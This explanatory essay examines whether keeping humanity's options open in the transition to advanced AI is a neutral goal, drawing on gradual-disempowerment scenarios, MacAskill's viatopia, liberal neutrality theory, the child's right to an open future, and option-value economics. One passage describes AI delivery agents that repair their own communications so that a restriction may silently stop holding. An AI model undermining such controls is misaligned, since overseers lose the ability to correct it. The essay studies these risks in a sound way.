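# Is Keeping Options Open a Neutral Goal or a Hidden Value Choice?

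## What keeping options open means and why it is proposed for AI

For a society, keeping options open means acting now so that people later can still bring about many different futures. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and the long-term future recommend this aim as a guide for the coming decades. They reason that humanity stays in control as long as it can still change course, and that people who disagree about what a good future looks like can all want that ability, since any of them may need it. Critics doubt that the aim is that neutral. They suspect it favours some people and some views of the good over others, and they think its supporters understate its drawbacks.

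The idea is older than the present concern with AI. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reconstructs the "dilemma of control" that David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and costly. In 1908, for example, the motor car was still easy to redesign, but nobody could foresee what it would do to city air. Collingridge advised societies to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply, or, as he also put it, to "keep your future options open", because he did not believe that better forecasting would solve the dilemma. He also warned that flexibility is usually expensive.

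### Losing influence while every machine obeys

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to catastrophe than most accounts of AI risk, in which a system suddenly escapes human control and seizes power. Economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government funded by taxes needs productive citizens, and one that relies on soldiers has to reckon with soldiers who refuse an order. If AI does the work instead, that dependence disappears. People's deliberate pressure on these systems weakens too, because a strike achieves little when nobody needs the strikers' labour. The paper cites the precedent of rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and can ignore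 their citizens more than other governments can.

People could lose influence without anyone intending it. A ministry automates its casework to save money, a firm drops human oversight because its rivals have done so, and a state that holds back falls behind others. Each AI system may do exactly what its operators specified while the overall outcome moves away from what people want. A remedy in one area can also do damage in another. If a government supports displaced workers out of taxes on AI profits, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer relies on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but no longer direct society, and a severe one, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They think the loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible".

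*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this scenario and in a related one by Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption could be wrong, because a society in serious economic and political trouble might not keep up the investment that AI needs. The scenario also relies on analogy. No state has ever run without human labour, and oil states are only a partial precedent because they still employ human officials and police. The scenario is best read as a plausible mechanism, with no estimate of its likelihood. Even so, it raises a problem about what "control" means.

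### Control as the ability to change course

If every AI system in the scenario obeys, people must have lost something other than obedience. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that disempowerment becomes permanent only once people have no realistic way of restoring their influence. Handing authority to machines is not yet disempowerment, they argue, because people may keep the right to decide, substitutes for the machines, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

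In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They describe humanity's control as its collective capacity to "set and reset goals" that determine which future it lives in. By this definition, people could stay in control without directly supervising any AI. They could also lose control even if no AI gained it.

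Control requires more than the ability to change course, although the definition makes the two easy to equate. Half of the definition concerns achieving goals, and a parliament that can pass any law but sees none carried out can keep resetting its goals without controlling anything. Chin and colleagues also insist that control always belongs to someone, so one group may have it in a situation where another has lost it. The claim that "humanity can still change course" therefore does not specify who would change it.

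Versions of the view now appear well outside academic work. *Claude’s Constitution*, in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, states that humanity need not get everything about the transition to powerful AI right but must "avoid irrecoverable mistakes". A society could meet this modest demand even if it left itself few options. The architect Indy Johar, in an essay for Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, asks for much more. He wants civilisation to preserve and expand its degrees of freedom so that it can respond to unforeseen shocks, and he calls this "a first-order strategic variable, not a moral preference". Johar contrasts his position with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important moral considerations today. As he reads them, longtermists care that civilisation continues, which it could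 do with far fewer people and far fewer possible futures. People can therefore want to keep options open without being longtermists, though many of the aim's defenders are.

### Viatopia

One of those longtermists, the philosopher William MacAskill of the research nonprofit Forethought, named the aim and made it part of a larger plan. His essay *Viatopia* (2026) discusses what should follow superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. He observes that many large companies are racing to build superintelligence, but almost nobody has described what a good society would look like after it arrives.

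A viatopia is an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. The word means "by way of this place". MacAskill compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will help, and to travellers lost in the wilderness who climb to higher ground to look around. People act in both comparisons, and the travellers have to leave some paths behind to see more.

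MacAskill contrasts the idea with two rivals. Utopians work out the ideal final society and aim straight for it. Later generations have found one supposed utopia after another repellent, and MacAskill expects our descendants to judge ours the same way. The second rival is protopianism, a term coined by the futurist Kevin Kelly for what the philosopher Karl Popper had earlier called piecemeal engineering. Protopians solve the most urgent problems one at a time, without picturing a final society. MacAskill has some sympathy with them but thinks their method fails when many huge problems arrive together. For example, a society could speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down and invest in wisdom and security. Someone who looks only at the next problem has no way to rank these options and may choose the quicker gain.

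The newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines viatopia precisely in a footnote. A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, and the probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and a worthless future is worth 0, a society with even odds of the two has an expected value of 50 and just qualifies. A society that is certain to end at 50, with nothing left to choose, also qualifies, so the definition does not require keeping options open.

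MacAskill treats open options as a likely means of helping a society steer. He first lists "societal primary goods", which are useful to a society whatever its aims. He then lists conditions that help a society steer, starting with "preserving optionality", which means keeping a wide variety of futures possible. The other conditions are people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values, debate in which better arguments win out over time, decision procedures that help people realise what they value, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn all this. He presents the list as provisional, and its first and last items are in tension, because an arrangement that nobody can easily overturn closes off an option. MacAskill accepts that there is a tension in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He uses the term "lock-out" for fixing in place a deliberately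 open-ended process, as the United States Constitution does at its best. Another of his examples is a rule against settling other star systems before 2100, which is itself a large decision, meant to stop anyone from making a larger one too early.

### Options, reversal, delay and pace

The phrase "keeping options open" is used for four things that can occur separately. *Optionality* is the range of futures an agent or society can still bring about. *Reversibility* is the ability to return to something close to the state before a change, without too much loss or effort. *Delay* is putting off a decision. *Slowing down* is letting a change already under way continue at a slower pace.

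Having many options, being able to reverse a choice, delaying it and acting slowly are different things, and each can occur without the other three. A government that must choose this week among ten valleys for a dam has many options, but it is not waiting or building slowly, and the valley it floods will stay flooded. A country that puts its clocks forward tonight can put them back next month, though the change is immediate and there are only two settings. A patient who postpones the only operation that would help until the tumour is inoperable has delayed, but the operation never began, no alternative exists, and the lost chance cannot be recovered. A lorry driver who takes a one-way tunnel at half speed is moving slowly, but has already set off, cannot turn round, and has only one exit.

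The patient's case matters most for AI policy, because people easily assume that waiting is the cautious choice that keeps everything open. Collingridge, as Croy reports, called time a "powerful closer of options". In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill argues that a ban on new training runs today would let laggards catch up with the few leading companies, leaving more developers at the frontier, some of them less scrupulous. Everyone could also keep stockpiling chips during the ban, so if one party broke it, progress would be faster than before. He does want to slow down, or even pause, when AI systems carry out AI research themselves. He expects that period to be the fastest and most dangerous, and he expects that by then researchers will have more capable AI to help them and governments will be more alert. His forecast may be wrong, but if it is right, a delay now would leave humanity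 less able to steer AI development during the period when it most needs to.

### An example: the welfare office

Suppose a state pays benefits to two million people through 4,000 caseworkers. It is deciding whether to hand all of this work to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents would take applications, check who is eligible, make the payments and hear first appeals, more cheaply and with fewer errors. The state must also decide whether to keep paying 400 human caseworkers who would handle real cases every week and could take the system back.

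The state in this example is invented, but real states face the same pressures. Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, reports that Michigan, Nevada, West Virginia and other US states have invested in AI that analyses cases in the federal food-aid programme, which serves roughly 36 million people, and flags possible problems. They have a financial incentive to do so, because under a new law most states with payment error rates of at least 6% will eventually have to pay up to 15% of the cost of benefits. The national error rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. Cuts are also making it harder to keep humans as a back-up. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes an IT official at the US Agriculture Department, which oversees the food-aid programme.

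In the invented state, optionality is the range of welfare systems it could still run in ten years, such as one with stricter tests, a flat payment to everybody, or wide discretion for local offices. The 400 caseworkers make the handover reversible. Signing the contract two years from now would be delay, and handing over one county at a time would be slowing down. Delay alone might achieve very little. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that they think machines will soon replace, so after two years fewer people could know how to do the job.

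Companies have already made reversals of this sort. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments firm Klarna introduced an AI assistant for customer service. By the company's own figures, the assistant did the work of 700 agents and cut the time to settle routine queries from eleven minutes to under two. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna could reverse the change partly because there were still customer-service workers to hire. Chin and colleagues recommend that organisations give AI more responsibility in small steps, reduce its role when it does worse than what it replaced, and keep a fallback plan throughout.

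A welfare office might not find it so easy. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", the point past which institutions can no longer rebuild lost human capacity by normal means. Rebuilding would still be physically possible, but it would take so much money for so long that no institution would find it rational to pay when a well-functioning AI system was available. On this account, a formal right of appeal is not a safeguard in itself, because a channel for objections can give an institution the legitimacy to delegate still more.

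The state may also struggle to tell which side of the threshold it is on. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that runs deliveries. Closing a region to them once worked by cutting off information, but as the agents learn, they store verified routes and find ways to repair their own communications, so the same order may no longer keep the region closed. Output and compliance look the same whether or not the restriction would still hold, until someone actually requests it. For the welfare office, this suggests giving one county back to the caseworkers for a month to see what happens.

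It is harder to say how many caseworkers to keep. The money for the 400 salaries could also go to the people on benefits. Croy objected to Collingridge that nobody can decide how much flexibility to keep without some forecast of how often things will go wrong and how badly, and such forecasts are least reliable early in a technology's life.

Critics of keeping options open raise three further objections. The first is that some of what people lose while a society waits never comes back. The second is that keeping options open favours whoever holds power now, because they keep it while everyone else deliberates. The third is that some good futures come about only if people give up the freedom to change their minds.

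## What it would take for the goal to be neutral

Whether these objections show that the goal takes sides depends on what "neutral" means. Political philosophers have argued about the word for half a century, because many liberals hold that a state should not favour any of its citizens' conceptions of the good, meaning their views about what makes a life or a society go well.

### Reasons, aims and effects

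A policy has *neutrality of justification* when the reasons for it do not depend on one conception of the good being better than another. It has *neutrality of aim* when the people who adopt it are not trying to help or hinder any conception. It has *neutrality of effect* when it does not make some conceptions easier to realise than others.

Neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification usually go together, but a policy can have one without the other. If a government funds monasteries because it thinks monastic life is holy, its policy has neither. If it wants the monasteries to thrive only because they attract tourists, its aim favours one way of life, but its justification does not rank that way of life above any other.

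Most of the dispute has been about whether neutrality depends on a policy's reasons or its effects. Joseph Raz, a critic of liberal neutrality, measured neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) by how far a policy helps or hinders each party. Will Kymlicka argued in 1989 that liberals such as John Rawls had never promised equal effects. Some ways of life lose followers when people choose freely, and on Kymlicka's view the state wrongs nobody if its reasons were neutral. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls claimed neutrality of aim for his theory and gave up neutrality of effect as impracticable.

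Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), gives the example of legislators who establish an official church with no idea whether its teachings are true. They choose the majority's religion because they expect citizens to respect the state more if it shares their faith, which will help the state govern. Their reasons don't include a belief that the religion is better than its rivals. The policy still gives it an official advantage, and Patten expects many people to find that plainly non-neutral.

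The invented welfare office has the same structure. The state keeps 400 caseworkers so that a later government can still choose among strict tests, a flat payment to everybody and wide local discretion. Supporters of all three systems can accept that reason. But caseworkers know how to judge individual cases, so keeping them makes it easy to return to tests or discretion. A flat payment needs little more than a list of names and bank accounts, and its supporters would rather hand out the money spent on the 400 salaries.

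Even a judgment about effects depends on the baseline, the situation against which we measure a gain or loss of options. The reserve helps supporters of local discretion if the baseline is an office with no human staff, but it is a loss to them if the baseline is today's 4,000 caseworkers. Patten proposes a different test, neutrality of treatment, which a state passes if its policies give rival conceptions equivalent help or hindrance, whether or not they then do equally well. The state in the example would come closer to passing if it also paid to keep a flat payment ready for use.

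Defenders of keeping options open are unlikely to be able to show that the goal affects everyone equally. A rule against settling other star systems before 2100 would greatly frustrate people who want to leave soon, but not people who want humanity to stay on Earth. The defenders' best argument is that the justification for the goal is neutral.

### The argument from all-purpose means

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

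1. People with very different ends all need certain means.
2. Open options are one of those means, because any group may find that society's present course rules out the future it wants, or may change its mind about which future that is.
3. So people with very different ends all have reason to keep options open.

If the argument works, nobody has to settle which ends are best before accepting the conclusion.

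The first premise comes from Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagines people in an "original position", choosing the principles of their society without knowing their place in it or their conception of the good. To give them a way to compare principles, Rawls supposes that they want *primary goods*, the things a rational person wants whatever else that person wants. The primary goods that a society distributes are rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect.

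MacAskill applies the idea to whole societies. His "societal primary goods" are meant to benefit a society whatever futures its people aim at, and he suggests five:

- material abundance
- advanced science and technology
- enough cooperation to prevent war and other contests that leave everyone worse off
- the means to benefit from trade
- a very small risk of catastrophe

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, similarly call good institutions "all-purpose goods", because they help with almost any large problem, from pandemics to international crises. MacAskill lists optionality separately from his five, among the conditions that help a society steer towards the best states and away from dystopias. The second premise therefore goes a step beyond what he wrote, though a natural one.

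The conclusion gives everyone a reason, but it may be weak. Suppose three groups want three different futures, and society can choose now or after a century of open debate. The largest group has a 60% chance of getting its way now and expects that chance to fall to 40% after the debate. A member who is certain that the group is right should want society to choose now. A second member agrees with the forecast but thinks the group's view has only a 50% chance of being right, and each rival view 25%. For her, choosing now has a 40% chance of leading to the right future (0.6 × 0.5 for her own group's view, plus 0.4 × 0.25 for the other two). If she thinks that chance would be 60% after the debate, she should want to wait.

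These two people agree about who will probably win but differ over whether their own side could be mistaken and whether a long debate would reveal it. Doubting oneself and trusting debate don't require ranking one conception of the good above another, so the argument can keep its neutrality of justification. But it gives a much weaker reason to people who have no such doubts, or who regard doubt as a failing. They might still want open options as insurance against losing, but that won't help persuade a group that expects to win.

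### Are primary goods good for everyone?

Two critics attacked Rawls's version of the first premise in 1973. Thomas Nagel, in "Rawls on Justice", accepted that primary goods help with many individual plans of life, but thought they were less useful to people who believe that a good life is possible only in a particular kind of society, such as one whose members work together to develop the higher human capacities. Nagel wrote, as quoted by Patten, that the original position presupposes "a liberal, individualistic conception" of the good. Adina Schwartz, in "Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods", described a socialist who thinks people live well by developing themselves through their work and in close relations with others. This socialist wants only modest wealth and thinks that a society organised around getting more would harm her.

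Rawls gave part of an answer. In *A Theory of Justice* he pointed out that nobody has to accept a larger share than they want, and that nobody suffers from having a greater liberty. In "Fairness to Goodness" (1975) he added that a just society need not produce self-absorbed individuals. He expected most people to belong to associations and share some ends, which they can pursue with their liberties and income. In later work he tied primary goods to an ideal of citizens as free and equal persons who can form and revise their own ends. That ideal explains why these goods matter, but it is a moral one, and people who think some ends should never be open to revision may reject it.

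The reply that people can decline what they don't want works for a monk who gives away his income. It works less well for Schwartz's socialist, because she objects to the society around her, which she can't decline.

This weakness matters more for MacAskill's list than it did for Rawls's, because every item on it belongs to a society as a whole. A farming community that values simplicity can refuse to buy the machines, but its children still grow up next door to material abundance, and the community has to live with whatever powers its neighbours have gained from science. The objection therefore applies directly to abundance and technological capability. It applies less to the ability to trade, since a group can have that ability and seldom use it, although a people that holds its land sacred gains little from being able to exchange it.

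A low risk of catastrophe and coordination to avoid war come closest to being neutral goals, because almost any way of life needs its followers to stay alive. Not everyone agrees even on these. Schmidt and Barrett note that some views in population ethics count human extinction as neutral or even good, apart from its effects on people living at the time. Someone with such a view can still want to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone alive today.

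The steering conditions are the least neutral. One of them is widespread reflection on values, which may dissolve a tradition based on obedience or revelation. Optionality similarly conflicts with the ideal of a covenant that later generations cannot reopen. Rawls's remark that nobody suffers from a greater liberty does not help people who hold this ideal, because they want certain liberties not to exist. MacAskill could drop or reword an item on his provisional lists, but he could hardly drop reflection and still have a society that thinks its way to a better future.

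### A child's right to an open future

MacAskill's comparison with a teenager is close to a case that philosophers have debated for decades. Parents have to guide their children, but Ebels-Duggan observes in *Featured Philosop-her* that people generally think it suspect to impose a conception of the good on someone else, and that children are especially vulnerable to this. To resolve this tension, Joel Feinberg proposed in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) that parents should keep a child's options accessible until the child is an adult who can choose among them.

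Feinberg was responding to *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth* recounts how the US Supreme Court exempted Amish children from a compulsory schooling law because their parents believed that secular education threatened their religious, agricultural way of life. Feinberg thought the parents were severely limiting their children's lives and careers. He argued that children hold some adult freedoms "in trust", meaning that they can't use these freedoms yet but other people can already violate them. A two-month-old baby can't walk down the pavement, but anyone who cuts off the baby's legs has violated its future right to do so. Feinberg also held, in a passage quoted in *Is selecting better than modifying?*, that irreversible decisions should wait until the child is mature enough to make them. The case for keeping humanity's options open is close to this argument,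 with humanity as the child and a wiser society as the adult.

Feinberg sometimes wrote that children should reach maturity with "as many open options, opportunities, and advantages as possible". Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, tests this demand on two families. Graeme's local church admits only people it baptised as infants. He refuses its offer to baptise his baby daughter at home, free of charge and with no further duties, so she can never join. Shamina takes a better job in another city, where her musical son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. Both parents have closed options they could have kept open, and Millum finds it implausible that either has violated their child's rights.

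He thinks it more plausible that children are owed a reasonable range of important options. But the right to an open future does not settle which options are important, so we need other values to decide. Millum (2025), in *No right to an open future*, goes further and argues that talk of such a right only obscures the considerations that matter, such as the child's interests. MacAskill's phrase "a wide variety of futures" leaves a similar question unanswered. He does not ask for every possible future, so anyone who applies the phrase has to decide which ones to include, unless there is some value-free way of counting them.

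Claudia Mills objected to the ideal itself in *The child's right to an open future?* (2003). According to Camporesi's *Bend it like Beckham!* (2013), Mills argued that no upbringing can keep everything open, because lives are finite and each choice closes others. Mills also thought that trying would be bad for children, because parents would hurry them through a "smorgasbord" of activities and they would miss deeper experiences and idle time to play without a goal. *Bodily integrity and autonomy of the youngest children* likens such a childhood to waiting in a long corridor of doors without entering any of the rooms.

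Mianna Lotz replied to Mills in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006). Camporesi finds much of Mills's analysis compelling but agrees with Lotz that it applies more to competitive parents than to Feinberg, who accepted that parents narrow a child's future simply by living as they choose. This clears Feinberg of recommending that parents fill a child's week with varied lessons, but parents still have to choose between breadth and depth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* entry gives the example of a gifted child who trains intensively in music and may lose other careers. A parent who refuses the training keeps those careers open but probably rules out one as a concert musician. Because each choice closes some options, the parent has to judge which life is more worth having available.

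*Liberalism, Neutrality, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2019) makes a similar point about whole ways of life. Modern society offers young adults many more options than the Amish do. If it also offered every Amish option, a secular upbringing would only add to what an Amish child has. But some ways of living are available only within the faith group, so each upbringing offers something the other lacks. The article concludes that a state cannot pursue the largest set of options for each child on neutral grounds, because the state would have to hold that an autonomous life is better, a conception of the good that the Amish may not share. The article favors state neutrality, which means mostly leaving such communities alone.

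### Where humanity differs from a child

Mills's objection loses some force when applied to a whole society. One child can't become both a concert pianist and a champion swimmer, but a society can contain both. It can have breadth and depth together as long as the different ways of life can coexist. Many of the large choices about AI don't allow this. For example, a world in which nobody builds superintelligence can't include a country that builds it.

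Feinberg's argument also depends on a guardian. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) describes the guardian in his model as a trustee, who protects the child's rights partly against the parents and partly against the child. In *Yoder*, a court also decided between the parents and the state. Humanity has no such guardian. The governments and companies that would hold its options in trust have their own views about the future and their own stake in it, and there is no outside authority to whom anyone could appeal.

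Children, moreover, come of age on a known date. Some competent seventeen-year-olds have to wait for their rights, but an older version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the fixed age because testing each person would be worse. People would have to agree on how to test for competence, the test could be biased against some group, and officials could misuse it for their own ends. Humanity has no set age of maturity. If it is to keep its options open until it is wise enough to choose, somebody has to judge when that is, and they would face the same three problems. They could also keep finding that humanity is not ready.

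The comparison with childhood also implies that people alive now lack the capacity to choose well about the long-term future. The encyclopedia notes that an adult may take up a sport that risks leaving her disabled, while a child may not make choices that limit what her adult self can do. Part of the reason is that children lack the capacity to choose well. The same may be true of humanity today, but someone who wants to decide now would dispute it.

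The case for keeping options open is in one respect stronger for humanity than for a child. Millum objects that nobody can respect a young child's autonomy, because the child has none yet. But a policy that keeps a society's options open also protects adults who can already choose and may want to choose again in ten years.

### Disguised and open value choices

A goal can depend on values without hiding them. Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value when people adopt it for reasons that are not neutral. The United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden. A constitution might protect all speech equally because its framers, like John Stuart Mill, want the truth to come out. Patten likewise defends state neutrality as a way to give people a fair opportunity for self-determination. He accepts that, as a result, the state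 owes no neutrality to conceptions of the good hostile to other people's self-determination, and that other important values can sometimes outweigh the neutrality it does owe.

Keeping options open becomes a disguised value choice when its defenders present it as free of value commitments. Johar comes close to doing this when he treats his aim as strategy and denies that it is a moral preference. A strategy serves some end, and his end is a civilisation that can respond to shocks. Somebody has to decide what such a civilisation should preserve and who should pay for the spare capacity. MacAskill is more open about his values, since he defines viatopia by how good its prospects are. But his claim that societal primary goods benefit a society whatever futures its people aim at is harder to defend, for the reasons Nagel and Schwartz gave.

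One way to test whether keeping options open hides a value choice is to ask which options its defenders would be glad to lose. Permanent slavery and extinction are both options. Defenders can explain why neither deserves protection if they openly value people's ability to reconsider how they live, but not if they claim to value only the number of available futures.

The claim that the goal is neutral is attractive because neutrality would lend it legitimacy. In *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill*, Rudisill finds that both philosophers, despite their different kinds of liberalism, make neutrality crucial to the state's claim to legitimacy. Schmidt and Barrett describe a common theory on which laws are legitimate only if they can be justified to all reasonable citizens in light of their diverse values. Many longtermist policies would struggle to meet this standard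 because most citizens do not share longtermist priorities. A policy that every citizen had reason to accept would meet it easily, so defenders of keeping options open give up an advantage if they admit that their goal depends on contested values.

They can still try to persuade people. Schmidt and Barrett do this when they suggest that longtermists should prefer freedom as a default. Their reasoning is that people who are unsure which values are correct should avoid locking any in, and that free societies may be better places for experiment and moral progress. This assumes that there is more to learn about values and that a society should want to learn it. A citizen who believes that her scripture already contains the answer can follow this reasoning and still vote against the policy.

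## How economists derive the value of waiting

The citizen who is sure of her scripture has nothing to gain from learning more. In the 1960s and 1970s, economists worked out what waiting is worth to people who might still learn something. They had dams and forests in mind, because flooding a canyon is irreversible.

### The Hells Canyon dam

Hells Canyon, on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon, is the deepest gorge in North America. Its steep walls and the river's strong flow also make it an exceptionally good site for a hydroelectric dam. When power companies applied to build one, the US Supreme Court directed the Federal Power Commission, which licensed dams, to consider the canyon's scenic value. *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon* (Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) describes the calculation that followed.

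By the usual method, the dam's benefit was $2.9 million a year, and the fishing and hunting it would destroy or spoil were worth about $895,000. The benefit therefore seemed to be about three times the loss. Krutilla and Cicchetti objected that the first figure would fall over time and the second would rise. The dam's benefit was the money it saved compared with the next cheapest power station, and that saving would shrink as power stations improved. The cost of power from fuel-burning plants had been falling by about 4.5% a year for two decades. But nobody can make another canyon, so its value would rise as more and richer people wanted to visit.

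Allowing for technical progress lowered the dam's gross benefit by only 5 to 10%, but it halved the net benefit because the alternative was almost as cheap. At a discount rate of 9%, the dam's net benefit had a present value of $13.8 million. On the same assumptions, each dollar of first-year benefit from the intact canyon, growing over time, had a present value of about $172. The canyon therefore had to yield about $80,000 in its first year to match the dam, and its estimated benefit was eleven times that. Other plausible growth and discount rates put the required sum between roughly $40,000 and $147,000, still well below the estimate.

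*The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) put the reasoning into a general model. In the model, a planner should sometimes refuse a development whose current benefits exceed its costs, if she would soon want to undo it and could not. The companies should build the dam "immediately, if at all", because its benefits were falling relative to the canyon's. Fisher and colleagues concluded that even the most profitable dam was not worth building. The dam was never built, and Congress made the canyon a national recreation area in 1975.

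The argument relied on irreversibility but not on learning. Krutilla and Cicchetti named option value as a loss but did not price it, because their analysis already favored preserving the canyon. A planner who trusts their forecasts has a reason to preserve the canyon but not to delay the decision, because she expects to make the same one next year.

### What learning adds

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied planners who are unsure about the future. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. The result now named after Arrow, Fisher and Henry is that a planner will take irreversible steps too often if she replaces each uncertain benefit with its average and ignores the fact that she will know more later.

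An example with two periods and no discounting shows why. A planner can develop a forest or preserve it. Development is irreversible and yields a benefit of 4 in each period. Preservation yields 3 in the first period. In the second, it yields 10 if a plant in the forest turns out to provide a medicine and 0 if not, with both outcomes equally likely.

- Developing now gives 4 + 4 = 8.
- Preserving gives 3 + 5 = 8 if the planner will learn nothing about the plant, since 5 is the average of 10 and 0.
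- Preserving gives 3 + (10 + 4)/2 = 10 if she finds out about the plant before the second period. She keeps the forest if the plant is useful and develops it if not.

The *quasi-option value* is the gain from being able to learn before making the irreversible decision, which here is 10 − 8 = 2. All of it comes from the half of cases where the plant is useless and she now gets 4 instead of 0.

The bias appears if development pays 5 in the first period instead of 4. Developing now then gives 9. A planner who ignores the chance to learn values waiting at only 8, so she develops, although waiting would have given her 10. If development pays 7 in the first period, developing now gives 11 and is the right choice. The quasi-option value is still 2, because what she could learn is worth as much as before, but she would give up more than that by waiting.

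Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, prove the general result for a choice between full development and none. If the planner develops now, she has no choice left in the second period, so learning makes no difference. If she preserves, learning lets her pick the better course in each case, whereas without it she has to pick a single course for all cases. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the best outcomes is never smaller than the best of the average outcomes. The prospect of learning can therefore raise the value of preserving, but not the value of developing.

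The planner cares only about the average, so the result does not depend on a dislike of risk. An older notion of option value did depend on people's attitude to risk and could be negative. Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to distinguish theirs from it, as Fisher (1997) recounts in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, shows algebraically that developing early lowers the planner's second-period payoff only if the plant is useful. If the plant is useless, she will develop in the second period anyway. If it is useful, early development leaves her with 4 instead of 10. She has an even chance of losing 6, an expected loss of 3, so development must beat preservation by more than 3 in the first period. Since preservation yields 3 in that period, development has to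 yield more than 6. A planner who ignores learning would develop for anything above 4.

Fisher and Hanemann also applied the method to a partly realistic case. Botanists had found a perennial wild relative of corn in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. If its habitat survived, breeders might use the plant to make corn cheaper to grow. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance of any benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion. The expected future benefit was $0.763 billion for preserving the land and $3.111 billion for developing it. Even so, the option value was $0.328 billion, so the land should be developed now only if the current gain from development exceeded the current gain from preservation by at least that much. Preserving the land for now could be worthwhile even though development would probably be the better use, because the planner could still develop it after learning the breeders'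 results.

People seem to follow this logic at least some of the time. In their laboratory study *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (1996), Rauchs and Willinger found strong support for Henry's prediction that people take less irreversible positions when they expect more information.

However, the proof depends partly on the choice being all-or-nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need changing when a planner can develop any fraction of the land.

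### Quasi-option value and real-option value

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached a related idea from finance in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They compared a company's chance to invest to a call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. In their example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will change permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%. Building now has an expected net value of $600. Waiting a year, and then building only if the price has risen, is worth $773 today. The $173 difference is the *real-option value*.

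This figure combines a gain from learning with a cost of delay. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, show how to separate them. If the company waited a year and then built the factory whatever the price, it would get the same expected $600 a year later. That is worth $545 today, so delay alone costs about $55. Seeing the price before deciding adds about $227, which is the quasi-option value. The net gain from waiting is $173, allowing for rounding.

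Fisher argued that real-option value and quasi-option value were the same. His derivation subtracts the value of the best plan without learning from the value of the best plan with learning, and cancels the terms for acting now. This cancellation is valid only if waiting is the best plan in both cases. In the forest example, when development pays 7 in the first period, the best plan with or without learning is to develop at once, which yields 11. The real-option value is therefore zero, while the quasi-option value is 2.

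| First-period gain from development | Develop now | Preserve, learn nothing | Preserve, then learn | Quasi-option value | Real-option value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 2 | Wait |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 1 | Wait |
| 7 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0 | Develop now |

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes quasi-option value from real-option value. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. Real-option value is the net gain that someone who will learn gets by waiting instead of acting now. If it is positive, she should wait. A positive quasi-option value isn't enough to settle the decision, because she also needs to know what acting now would bring and what being able to act later is worth even if she learns nothing, which Traeger calls the *simple option value*. In the factory example, the simple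 option value is $545. Adding the $227 from learning gives about $773, more than the $600 from building at once, so the company should wait.

Arguments for keeping humanity's options open often confuse these measures. Showing that we would learn a lot about AI by waiting ten years shows that waiting has a positive quasi-option value. Whether we should wait also depends on what we would lose by waiting.

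### Preferring larger menus

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's planner learns facts about the forest, but what she wants from it stays the same. Many defenders of open options expect people's values to change too. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) addresses this possibility.

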